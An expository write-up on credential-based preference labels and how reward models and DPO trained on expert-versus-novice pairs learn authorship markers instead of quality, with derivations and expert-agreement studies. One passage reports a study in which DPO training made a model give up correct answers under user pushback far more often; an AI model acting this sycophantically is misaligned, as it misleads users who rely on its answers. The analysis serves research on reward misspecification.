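# Preference labels based on author credentials, and what reward models learn from pairing experts with novices

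## Labelling a text as better because of who wrote it

Developers train language models partly on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two texts that answer the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Usually a person or another model reads both texts and picks one. Sometimes nobody compares them, and the text whose author has better credentials is marked as chosen. These labels take little effort to produce, but they are based on the assumption that the author with better credentials wrote the better text, which may not be true.

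Suppose a pupil adds 1/2 and 1/3 and answers 2/5. A novice tutor replies, "Good try, double check your work." An experienced teacher replies, "Is 2/5 more or less than the half you started with?" Someone marks the teacher's reply as chosen without reading either one. The label is probably right here, because the teacher's question lets the pupil see that the answer is smaller than one of the fractions being added.

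Real data look much like this invented example. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, took 700 chat sessions in which a novice tutor had responded to a young pupil's mistake in mathematics, and paid experienced teachers $40 an hour to write their own replies. The novices tended to give away the answer or tell the pupil to try again. Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *MathTutorBench*, trained a model to score tutoring and showed that it could tell expert from novice replies with high accuracy. A model can do that by recognising good teaching, but also by recognising that a teacher wrote the reply.

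### From a pair to a score

A reward model is a model trained to give a text a score, which developers then use to select or train the outputs of another model. In this kind of training it never sees a correct score, only pairs. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952, connects the two. For a prompt x and texts A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B), it sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

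The further A's score lies above B's, the more probable it is that A wins the comparison. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels probable. For a chosen text y⁺ and a rejected text y⁻ the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

which is close to zero when the chosen text scores well above the rejected one and grows when the order is wrong (0.05 at a gap of 3, 3.05 at a gap of −3). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

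Only the difference between the two scores matters. Anything that adds equally to both cancels out, so the topic of the question can't explain the label, but any difference between the two texts could.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual goal of reinforcement learning on a reward: produce texts that score highly, minus a penalty, weighted by a constant β, for drifting away from a frozen reference model. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model in training gives to text y, and π₀(y | x) for the reference model's. The best solution to that problem gives each text a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

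r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x.

The last term is the same for both texts in a pair, so it cancels. What remains goes into the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))).

The model learns to raise the chosen text's probability, relative to its starting value, above the rejected text's. The log-ratio serves as the score, which Rafailov and colleagues call an implicit reward. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise says that DPO "is learning a reward model at its core". A label that distorts a reward model can therefore distort DPO training in the same way, and with DPO a developer has no separate scorer to test before the language model itself changes.

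Both methods assume that some hidden reward produced the preferences. That reward could be the taste of the person who compared the texts. If the by-line determined the label, there is no such taste to recover, but training still finds whatever scores would rank the expert's text higher.

### Who, if anyone, compared the texts

A judged label is a preference label from someone who read and compared both texts. A source label is based on who or what produced each text, without anyone comparing them. A credential-based label is a source label based on the standing of each text's human author, as when an expert's text is labelled better than a novice's.

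The word "expert" tends to blur the difference between judged and credential-based labels. A label is judged when an expert compares two anonymous texts, even if beginners wrote both, and credential-based when an expert's own text wins by default. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) assembles a benchmark of writing quality that contains both kinds. For one component, three experts ranked original New Yorker stories against versions by language models. For another, students from creative-writing programmes imitated paragraphs by award-winning authors, and the benchmark treats the original as the better text in all 150 pairs. The benchmark's summary table lists the annotator as "Expert" for both components.

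Anonymity matters when a judge chooses the label, because a judge who can see the authors' names may unintentionally base it on their credentials. In an experiment on online health information, Thon and Jucks (2017, *Believing in Expertise*) found that readers gave more credit to authors with medical credentials.

Source labels come in several forms:

- An expert's edit wins over the draft. Chakrabarty and colleagues built their reward models on a corpus of 1,282 model-written paragraphs, each paired with a professional writer's revision.
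- The author's standing fixes a score, as when the same team gave every paragraph by an award-winning author a 10 and every paragraph by a published student a 7.5.
- Human text wins over model text. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for reward models in counselling dialogue, marks the counsellor's original reply as chosen over a model's.
- A larger model's answer wins over a smaller model's, a rule that Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, used to train a reward model.

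Results from pairing a larger model with a smaller one, or a person with a machine, apply to author credentials only by analogy, because neither pairing compares a human expert with a human novice.

There are border cases. An editor has read the draft, so an edit carries some judgement, but the person vouching for the new version is the one who made it. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, work with what they call found judgments, such as prizes, paper acceptances and reader votes, 317 million of them on 2.8 million texts. Somebody did judge these texts, though seldom side by side. The verdict attaches to the text, whereas a credential follows an author through everything they write, good days and bad. (A famous name can of course sway a jury too.)

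Some automatic labels are not source labels, because they depend on the text itself. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes pairs in which the prompt requires, say, an answer in lowercase letters, and a program rather than a person checks whether each answer complies.

### Why developers use source labels

One reason to label texts by their source is to save money. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, puts a smaller contract for human preference labels at about $500,000 over six weeks, and expects the buyer to throw out a good part of the early batches. Using a model as the judge costs less, but it isn't free. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, replaced about $10,000 of GPT-4o annotation with a rule based on model size. Once the texts exist, labeling them by source adds no annotation cost. Experts' time still costs money if they write to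 order, but archives already hold many texts whose authors' standing is on record.

Source labels can also be used for tasks where quality is hard to check. Lambert argues that judged labels work because judging an answer is easier than writing one, but judging can still be hard. Geng and colleagues mention doctoral-level syntheses of scientific literature as work for which strong supervision costs too much, and creative prose has no answer key. Developers also can't assume that a model will judge well where experts are scarce. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova and Kochmar, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 337 pairs of tutor replies that people had already compared. The models matched the human verdict 58% to 66% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt. All three have since been superseded, so a current model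 would probably do better.

One argument for source labels is that skilled people often cannot say what makes a text good. Spangher and colleagues compared how well explicit criteria predict human verdicts with how well a model predicts them when it also learns directly from the texts. In humour, creative writing and peer review, the criteria accounted for only 61% to 85% of the preference that the fuller model could predict. Labelling by author requires no criteria, so the pairs will contain any qualities that experts put into their texts but cannot name. This is more a reason for hope than evidence for source labels, because the verdicts in the study were prizes, decisions and votes rather than credentials.

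### Three assumptions behind the label

The least demanding assumption is that, on average over many prompts, the experts' texts are better than the novices'. This is often plausible, provided that the credential certifies the skill the prompt calls for. Macina and colleagues found that language models' ability to solve mathematics problems did not translate directly into good teaching, and the same seems true of people.

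The label also assumes that the expert's text is better in each pair, which doesn't follow from experts writing better on average. Suppose the quality of both groups' texts follows a bell curve of the same width, with the experts' average one standard deviation higher. If each pair draws one text at random from each group, the expert's text is better about 76% of the time, so roughly a quarter of the labels are wrong. Some pairings do much better. *PRMB* reports that three licensed therapists who were shown 200 of its pairs picked the counsellor's reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of cases. Kim and colleagues, on the other hand, write that the assumptions behind their rules about model size and prompting "are often wrong", and they filtered the pairs before training.

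The most demanding assumption is that nothing else separates the two groups. In the tutoring data, the novices were replying to a child in a live session, while the teachers wrote their replies afterwards, from a transcript, for pay. Wang and colleagues also located the pupils' mistakes by searching the chats for stock phrases that the platform's tutors use to flag an error, such as "Good try", so stock phrases are likely to be common in the novice replies however skilled the tutors were. Petukhova and Kochmar similarly warn that the accuracy Macina and colleagues report may be inflated, because the novice replies are much weaker than the experts' and full of generic lines such as "try again". A reward model that had only learned to mark down those lines would separate the groups quite well. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the general rule that the choice of rejected texts determines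 which distinctions a reward model can learn. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with human and machine-written stories. Training on direct contrasts converged quickly but gave poor results, which they attributed to the large gap in quality and to surface differences.

This last assumption can fail even when the other two hold. A reward model may learn the wrong thing from labels that are all correct, because a stock phrase predicts the label as reliably as bad teaching does and is far easier to detect.

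### Quality and authorship markers

A reward model learns the wrong thing if it rewards authorship markers instead of quality. Quality here means how well a text does what the prompt asks, for the reader who asked it. An authorship marker is a feature that helps identify the author's group but does not itself make the text better. A rough test is to change only that feature and ask whether a competent reader who doesn't know who wrote the text would think it better or worse. If the reader's judgment would stay the same, and the feature still predicts the author's group, it is a marker.

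Long words are a good candidate for a feature that signals an expert author without making the text better, since replacing "use" with "utilise" does not improve advice. In *Tell-Tale Words*, Toma and D'Angelo (2015) found that, of the cues lay readers use to infer expertise from online medical advice, only long words helped them tell doctors' messages from laypeople's.

Markers can affect judged labels too. Lambert lists verbosity, formatting habits and flattery among the biases in preference data. But a marker affects judged labels only to the extent that it sways the judge, whereas it affects source labels whenever it is more common in one group than in the other, even if no reader would notice it.

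Precise terminology sometimes makes a text better and sometimes only shows who wrote it. *Expertise Style Transfer* (2020) draws on the Merck Manuals, a medical reference work with one version for health professionals and another for consumers. Where the professional version has "dyspnea", the consumer version has "shortness of breath". The two terms mean the same thing, so the choice between them shows only who is writing and for whom. The plain phrase is arguably better for a patient, and readers in Thon and Jucks's experiment did rate technical language lower. But "cardiac arrest" and "heart attack" are different conditions, so a text that distinguishes them is more accurate. When a reward model is trained on pairs that prefer doctors' texts to laypeople's, clinical terms will mostly appear in the chosen text, whether or not they improve it. Their value also depends on the prompt, because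 a term that answers a nurse's question exactly may mean nothing to a patient.

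## How often the expert's text is the better one

A credential-based label is a measurement with an error rate, which depends on how far ahead the experts are. The earlier figure of 76%, for bell curves one standard deviation apart, is one case of a general formula. Call the experts' average lead d, measured in standard deviations. In a random pair, the expert's lead over the novice then also follows a bell curve, or normal distribution. Its mean is d and its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of two independent quantities add up. The label is right whenever that lead is above zero, so

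P(expert's text is better) = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

| Experts' average lead (d) | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 36% |
| 1 | 76% | 24% |
| 2 | 92% | 8% |

If experts lead novices by half a standard deviation in text quality, the difference would show up clearly in the averages of a few hundred texts, but more than a third of the labels would still be wrong. For 95% of the labels to be right, the lead would have to be about 2.3 standard deviations.

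At d = 1, the novice's text is better in 24% of pairs, so labels that favor the expert are wrong for those pairs. In a third of them, the novice's text is better by more than one standard deviation, so the wrong labels aren't all near-ties.

The real error rate may be lower than the rate in the table, because both texts in a pair answer the same prompt. An easy prompt probably improves both texts, and this shared effect cancels out when they are compared. If the quality of the two texts has correlation ρ, the √2 in the formula becomes √(2(1 − ρ)). With ρ = 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 84% correct labels instead of 76%. A developer who estimates d from texts pooled over many prompts will therefore tend to overestimate the error rate.

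By the same formula, the therapists' 86% to 94% agreement with the labels in *PRMB* corresponds to a lead of roughly 1.5 to 2.2 standard deviations. But those pairs compare human counsellors with a model, and human experts' lead over human novices could be much smaller.

### Errors that nobody sees

Among 10,000 pairs with d = 1, about 7,600 labels are right and 2,400 are wrong, and they all look the same. Someone who compared the texts could call a pair a tie, say they were unsure, or pick the novice, but a rule based on the author's standing picks the expert every time. In training, each wrong label pushes the reward model's scores in the wrong direction.

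The usual checks don't find these errors. When people label pairs by judging the texts, a developer can ask a second person to relabel some of the pairs and count the disagreements. When the labels come from a rule about authors, a second person who applies the same rule will reproduce every label, even though about a quarter of them are wrong. Testing the reward model on new pairs can also mislead the developer if the same rule labelled them. A reward model that ranked every text by its true quality would match 76% of those labels, while one that only recognised experts would match all of them.

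Somebody therefore has to read a sample of pairs without knowing who wrote what. This needn't take long, since 200 pairs give the error rate to within about six percentage points. The trouble is that readers make mistakes too. Say the expert's text is better in a proportion p of pairs, and a reader picks the better text with probability a, whoever wrote it. The reader will then prefer the expert's text in

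p·a + (1 − p)(1 − a)

of the pairs. With p = 0.76 and a = 0.8 this comes to 66%. A developer who took the reader's choices as the truth would conclude that a third of the labels were wrong, when the real figure is a quarter.

### What ten safety researchers agreed on

We can trust such a check only as far as expert readers are reliable. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied their reliability on AI safety research proposals, which have no answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, so any disagreement among the researchers who judged them had to come from the texts or the researchers themselves, not from an author's reputation.

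The model inferred questions that might have prompted 93 proposals, which full-time researchers had written for a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. Baig and colleagues added some questions of their own, ending up with 45 questions and three new proposals for each. The judges were ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them read each set of three proposals, scored each proposal from 1 to 5 overall, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

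Two people who have just discussed something will agree more, so Baig and colleagues compared each researcher only with the two from the other conversation. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, and strong confidence alone raised it only a little, but agreement was 68% when the two were combined. Averaging the partners' original scores gave only 57%, so the conversations seem to have done more than average out two people's errors. However, the 68% comes from just 58 comparisons, 30 of them from the same researcher, and its sampling error is at least 12 percentage points either way.

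For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They allowed pairs of proposals written for different questions, and used no proposal more than ten times. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so in those cases they compared one person's score for one proposal with another person's score for the other. On the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full, agreement was 83%.

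These figures describe pairs on which a researcher had a firm view, and such pairs were rare. Four researchers comparing three proposals can make 12 pairwise judgments per question, or 540 over the 45 questions. Only 19 passed the filters for confidence and score gap. Labeling by source, by contrast, gives every pair a winner.

### Why they disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of them one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both had found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. So about a third were caused by problems that more careful reading or better information could fix.

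Other disagreements were more fundamental. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chances of finishing the project. Another 5% concerned how well the proposals answered the question, and the rest had various causes. One researcher, for example, defended a proposal to test whether jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, leave detectable traces, because it was simple and other work could build on it. The researcher's partner found it unoriginal and preferred a different proposal. After discussion, the first researcher scored the two proposals equally, but both researchers still leaned towards their original choices.

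Readers may disagree about which text is better because one of them misread it or because their tastes differ. If one misread it, there may well be a right label, and a second look can find it. But when two readers want different things from a research proposal, no single label is right for both, however it is assigned.

### Whether a model could do the checking

Using a language model to read the sample and save the experts' time would have worked badly on this task. The best of the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the researchers' labels, and the other models' results could be explained by chance. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

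The models had difficulty partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although they received the same instructions to ignore this as the researchers did. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points, but only 18 pairs were available for this test.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which worked alone, whereas the researchers' labels had gone through discussion and heavy filtering. Two researchers working alone agreed only 53% of the time, on a much less selective set of pairs. The 60% therefore doesn't show that a typical researcher, reading alone, would beat the best model. It does mean a model's verdict is weak evidence about which of two proposals these researchers would prefer.

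### Designers agree a little more

A graphic design dataset is also called *TASTE*. For it, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked ten professional designers to compare images that four models had produced from the same brief. The designers worked in two panels of five and judged nine criteria, with 80 briefs for each. They saw the images under code names, so a model's reputation couldn't influence them. They had to choose a winner each time and didn't discuss their choices.

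Zhu and colleagues report agreement between designers as Kendall's τ, the proportion of pairs that two people rank the same way minus the proportion they rank in opposite ways. The average ranged from 0.10 for colour harmony to 0.22 for whether the image contained the right text, which means that two designers agreed on about 55% to 61% of pairs. By the same measure, people ranking sushi agree on about 57% of pairs and people rating films on about 61%. The designers tended to agree more when they could check an image against the brief than when they had to rely on taste.

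In 17% of the comparisons all five designers chose the same image, in 36% four of them did, and in 47% the panel split three to two. This limits how well any label can do. Even a label that always followed the majority would match only 74% of the individual votes. Five people tossing coins would reach 69% by that measure, since there is always a majority of at least three. (Zhu and colleagues give 62.5% for random choices, but that is the proportion of pairs that would split three to two.)

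The 74% overstates how accurately a designer predicts the rest of the panel, because each designer's own vote helps to make the majority. Without that vote, and with a two-two tie counted as half right, the same splits give about 60%. Zhu and colleagues treat the 74% as that accuracy, and so as a ceiling for models trained on the votes. A small model they trained on the designers' choices reached 61%, so it may already predict the panel about as well as another designer would.

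Low agreement could mean that designers belong to camps with opposite tastes. Zhu and colleagues tested this by looking for circular majorities, where a panel prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random rankings would produce a circle for 21% of briefs, and the panels produced one for 6% to 15%, depending on the criterion. They conclude that the designers share a weak common ranking, with individual differences, and that there are no camps. They seem right about the common ranking, but the absence of camps doesn't follow, because a panel with three designers of one taste and two of exactly the opposite taste would never produce a circle.

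Experts asked to check credential-based labels would often disagree with each other. In these two datasets, two safety researchers agreed on 53% of pairs and two designers on about 58%, without discussion or filtering. Neither dataset compares experts' work with novices', so neither gives the error rate of the labels themselves.

### When experts' work loses

In some blind comparisons, experts' work has done no better than a machine's. These comparisons apply to human experts and novices only by analogy, but they test the same assumption, that the more credentialed source does better.

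Baig and colleagues also had researchers compare paraphrased human proposals with proposals from their model, and each side won about half the time. The judges also agreed with one another only about half the time, and this round had no discussion or confidence ratings. Judges choosing at random would have produced the same result even if the human proposals had been far better, so we can't conclude from the even split that a label favouring the human author is no better than chance.

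In a less formal trial in December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two machine-written proposals, the best of 40, in a real selection meeting for the fellowship programme. They competed with proposals from researchers at Anthropic, the nonprofit Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. The selectors didn't know that a model had written any of the proposals, and nobody noticed. One of the machine-written proposals came 37th out of 74, and the other came last.

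Suppose somebody had paired each of these two proposals with every human one and always marked the human text as better. If the 74 include both machine-written proposals, there are 144 such pairs, and the ranking supports the label in 108 of them, or 75%. All 36 errors involve the same machine-written proposal, for which the label is right exactly half the time. The average says little about how well the rule works for a particular text. (With two proposals and one meeting, the 75% is only an illustration.)

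Which text is better can also depend on which quality the reader is judging. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared new models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. A label favouring the political scientist would tend to be wrong about the design and right about the question, and a single preference label can't record both judgments.

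### Disagreement, skill and shared taste

It would be a mistake to infer from all this that expertise is empty. Agreement is a harsher measure than accuracy. If two readers each pick the better text with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

Readers who are right 80% of the time agree on only 68% of pairs. Readers who are right 62% of the time would be expected to agree on 53%, which is close to chance. The formula doesn't fit *TASTE* exactly, because Baig and colleagues compared confident researchers with others who might not have been confident, but it shows that fairly skilled readers can still have low agreement.

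The texts in these studies may also have been unusually close in quality. Baig and colleagues cut 80 proposals per question to three, through several rounds of selection, before showing any to the researchers. Agreement rose from 68% to 83% among pairs that a researcher had scored at least two points apart, although there were only 18 such comparisons. Experts who can't agree on which of two polished proposals is better might easily agree that both are better than a beginner's.

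The accuracy of a credential-based label depends on how well experts write, while agreement studies measure how consistently they judge. A teacher may reliably write better replies than a novice tutor and still disagree with colleagues about which of two good replies is better.

High agreement can also mislead, because the formula assumes that readers make their mistakes independently, and people with the same training probably don't. If they all favour a certain style, they can agree on nearly every pair and still be wrong in the same direction.

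The scoring guide for *TASTE* had judges rate ideas partly by who might have come up with them. A score of 5 meant an idea at the level of an experienced full-time researcher, and a score of 1 meant a typical idea from a language model. A proposal could therefore gain points by sounding like an experienced researcher's work, even though Baig and colleagues saw this risk and told the judges to focus on the concepts and not just pick out text that sounded machine-written. All ten judges also came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, so they may share habits that other safety researchers don't.

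Baig and colleagues asked five models to compare the proposals on separate qualities. In the final labels, the researchers tended to favour the proposals the models rated more novel, and those rated easier to complete tended to lose. The novel proposals may really have been better, or this group of researchers may simply like novelty. More agreement within the group wouldn't show which, because we would expect it in either case.

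Measurable results can settle whether the expert's work is better. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts the same research problems and let them design experiments, which a separate coding model carried out. The score depended on how much computing a participant needed to reach a given result, not on anyone's opinion of the plans. Across eight tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A rule that always preferred the experts' experiments would have done badly on these tasks, however much the experts agreed with one another.

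This doesn't contradict the models' poor scores on *TASTE*, because designing experiments and choosing between proposals are different skills. Not every task can be scored by its results, but tutoring sometimes can. A developer could give some pupils the teacher's reply and others the novice's, and count how many in each group then add 1/2 and 1/3 correctly.

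## What a reward model learns when the label follows the author

A reward model that uses only credential-based labels is trained on pairs of texts, one by an expert and one by a novice. The expert's text is always the chosen one, so predicting the label means predicting which text the expert wrote. The exact formula for the best possible score at this task contains no term for quality.

### The score that best predicts the author

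Write pE(y | x) for the probability that an expert answers prompt x with text y, and pN(y | x) for the probability that a novice does. Now suppose someone shuffles a cross-group pair and hands over texts a and b without names. Either the expert wrote a and the novice wrote b, or the other way round, and before reading them both are equally likely. Leaving out the prompt, which is the same throughout, Bayes' rule gives

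P(a is the expert's) = pE(a) · pN(b) / (pE(a) · pN(b) + pN(a) · pE(b)).

Dividing the top and bottom by pE(a) · pN(b) turns this into a logistic function:

P(a is the expert's) = σ(log[pE(a)/pN(a)] − log[pE(b)/pN(b)]).

van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, use the same step to pick one true sample out of any number of decoys.

The result has the form of the Bradley–Terry model, with one score for a and another for b. The training loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real ones, a property that Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, state for reward models in general. The best possible reward is therefore

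r(x, y) = log pE(y | x) − log pN(y | x) + a term that depends only on x.

The last term can be anything, because it cancels within a pair. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) notes the same freedom in a related training method. The rest is a log density ratio, which measures how expert-like a text is. It is 0 for a text that experts and novices are equally likely to write, and 3 for a text that experts are about 20 times as likely to write.

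Suppose that 20% of novice tutors' replies and 1% of teachers' replies open with "Good try", and that its use is independent of the rest of the reply. Opening with the phrase lowers the score by 3.2. If two replies are otherwise equally typical of teachers, the reward model assigns a 96% chance of being better to the one without it. An arithmetic mistake that teachers and novices make equally often does not change the score.

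Labels from a judge give a different ratio. Suppose both texts come from the same source, which produces text y with probability p(y), and a judge always picks the better one. Let F be the proportion of that source's texts that are worse than y. Chosen texts then have the distribution 2 · p(y) · F and rejected texts 2 · p(y) · (1 − F). The ratio of the two is F/(1 − F), because p(y) cancels. A text that is better than 90% of the source's texts gets a ratio of 9, whatever its style. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) proves a version of this for rankings of several texts, in which a better text never gets a lower ratio if the ranks are suitably weighted. The proof requires all the texts to come from one distribution and the ranking to come from their quality, and credential-based labels meet neither condition.

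### The same formula in DPO

Kim and colleagues also work out what DPO would produce if training reached its optimum. With credential-based labels, their result gives each text a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · (pE(y | x)/pN(y | x))^(1/β).

A small β makes the exponent large. If experts are twice as likely as novices to write one text and equally likely to write another, DPO with β = 0.1 multiplies the first text's probability by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 relative to the second's.

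If the formula is right, swapping the labels should reverse whatever the model learns, because the log ratio changes sign. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested this on pairs in which one language model had written every chosen text and another every rejected one. When the user objected to a correct answer, the trained model gave it up in about 12% of cases before DPO, 35% after DPO with the original labels and 0.6% after DPO with the labels swapped. The texts came from models, not people with different credentials, but the derivation is the same for both.

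### Groups that never overlap

If experts always use some feature and novices never do, pN is zero for every expert text and the log ratio is infinite, so no finite score minimizes the loss. Widening the gap between expert and novice scores from 3 to 10 lowers the loss from 0.05 to 0.00005, and widening it further lowers the loss again. How far apart the scores end up depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large scores.

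DPO has such a penalty, for moving away from the reference model, but it may not help much here. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) repeats a warning from earlier work that DPO overfits and in effect ignores the penalty when preferences are deterministic or nearly so. Credential-based labels create this situation whenever the texts reveal which author is the expert.

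A reward model's behaviour is also undefined on texts that neither experts nor novices would write, because its training pairs contain nothing like them. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes the same problem in networks that learn to tell real data from generated data. Training never visits points where both kinds of data have zero density, so the network's behaviour there is undefined.

### An example with two features

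Suppose each text has only two features, quality q and style s, where style helps identify whether an expert or a novice wrote the text but doesn't make it better or worse. Within each group, the two features are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Experts average 0.5 higher than novices on quality and 2 higher on style.

For a feature z on which novices average 0 and experts average d, the difference between the two log densities is

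−(z − d)²/2 + z²/2 = dz − d²/2.

The weight on each feature is the gap between the groups on that feature. The constant cancels within a pair, so the best possible reward is 0.5q + 2s.

| Score | Picks the expert's text in cross-group pairs | Picks the better text in within-group pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 64% | 100% |
| Style alone | 92% | 50% |
| 0.5q + 2s | 93% | 58% |

The 58% for within-group pairs (two texts from the same group, such as two by experts) comes from the correlation between reward and quality, which is 0.5/√(0.5² + 2²) = 0.24. If two normally distributed quantities have correlation ρ, a random pair falls in the same order on both with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 58% when ρ = 0.24.

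When an expert's text is paired with a novice's, the combined score picks the better text only 64% of the time, about as often as a rule that always picks the expert. When both texts come from the same group, it does little better than chance. In the score, an advantage of one standard deviation in style offsets a deficit of four standard deviations in quality.

The table also shows that learning quality improves accuracy only slightly here. A model that has learned only style gets 92% of the labels right, and learning quality as well raises this to 93%.

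### When better writers also sound more expert

Quality and style are probably not independent. Among both novices and experts, the better writers may also sound more like experts. Style would then be evidence of quality, but the correlation can also lower the weight the reward model gives to quality itself.

For any number of features, put the gaps between the groups into a vector δ and the variances and covariances within a group into a matrix C. If both groups have bell-curve distributions with the same C, the squared terms in the two log densities cancel, and the best weights w satisfy

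Cw = δ, or w = C⁻¹δ.

With two features and a within-group correlation c between them, these are two ordinary equations:

w_q + c · w_s = 0.5

c · w_q + w_s = 2

and their solution is

w_q = (0.5 − 2c)/(1 − c²), w_s = (2 − 0.5c)/(1 − c²).

| Correlation between quality and style | Weight on quality | Weight on style | Picks the better text in within-group pairs | Result when style is equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
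| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 58% | Prefers the better text |
| 0.25 | 0 | 2 | 58% | No preference |
| 0.5 | −0.67 | 2.33 | 58% | Prefers the worse text |

If the correlation between style and quality is 0.25, novices whose style is 2 standard deviations above the novice average are, on average, 0.5 standard deviations above it in quality, which is exactly the experts' lead in quality. Once we know a text's style, knowing its quality doesn't help us predict who wrote it, so the best reward gives quality no weight.

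At 0.5, a novice who writes in a typical expert's style is on average 1 standard deviation above the other novices in quality, whereas the average expert is only 0.5 above them. Among texts with the same style, the better ones are now more likely to come from novices, so the reward that best predicts the author is lower for the better ones.

Even then, the reward correlates positively with quality within each group's texts. The left-hand side of the first equation is the covariance between reward and quality within a group, and it is 0.5 for every value of the correlation c. Because style correlates with quality, the large weight on style more than offsets the negative weight on quality. A test on ordinary within-group pairs gives 58% in all three cases, so it can't distinguish them.

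When someone improves a text without changing its style, the score rises if the features are independent but falls if their correlation is 0.5. This difference also matters when a system searches many outputs for the highest score, since the search can find unusual combinations of style and quality.

### Causal and spurious features

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026, presented at ICML) derives similar equations for preference training in general. It divides a text's features into causal ones, which determine how good the text is, and spurious ones, which correlate with the label in the training data but don't affect quality. An authorship marker is spurious in this sense.

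They analyse DPO for a log-linear policy, in which the log-probability of a text is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a constant for each prompt. Let Δφ be the chosen text's features minus the rejected text's, and θ the change in the weights since the start of training. The DPO loss becomes

loss = −log σ(β θ · Δφ),

which is logistic regression on the feature differences. There is generally no closed formula for its minimum. Moya and colleagues therefore assume that the score gaps are small and replace the logistic function with a straight line, σ(z) ≈ ½ + z/4. Setting the average gradient to zero then gives

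Σθ = (2/β)μ,

where μ is the average of Δφ and Σ is the average of Δφ multiplied by its own transpose.

This equation resembles Cw = δ. For cross-group pairs, μ = δ and Σ = 2C + δδᵀ, so the solution always points in the same direction as C⁻¹δ. In the example with independent features and β = 1, the straight-line approximation gives 0.16q + 0.64s. The weights have the same one-to-four ratio as in the exact reward but are about a third as large.

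With one causal feature (c) and one spurious feature (s), the solution for the spurious weight is

θ_s = (2/β) · (Σ_cc μ_s − Σ_cs μ_c)/(Σ_cc Σ_ss − Σ_cs²).

Each term in the numerator is a separate way for a spurious feature to gain weight. According to Theorem 4.1 in the paper, the spurious weight is generically nonzero if either μ_s or Σ_cs is nonzero.

Moya and colleagues call the μ_s term mean bias. It arises when chosen texts have more of the spurious feature, on average, than rejected ones, and it acts from the first step of training. At the start, every weight in θ is zero and the gradient is −(β/2)μ, so each weight initially grows in proportion to the average gap in its feature between chosen and rejected texts. In the two-feature example, the weight on style at first grows four times as fast as the weight on quality.

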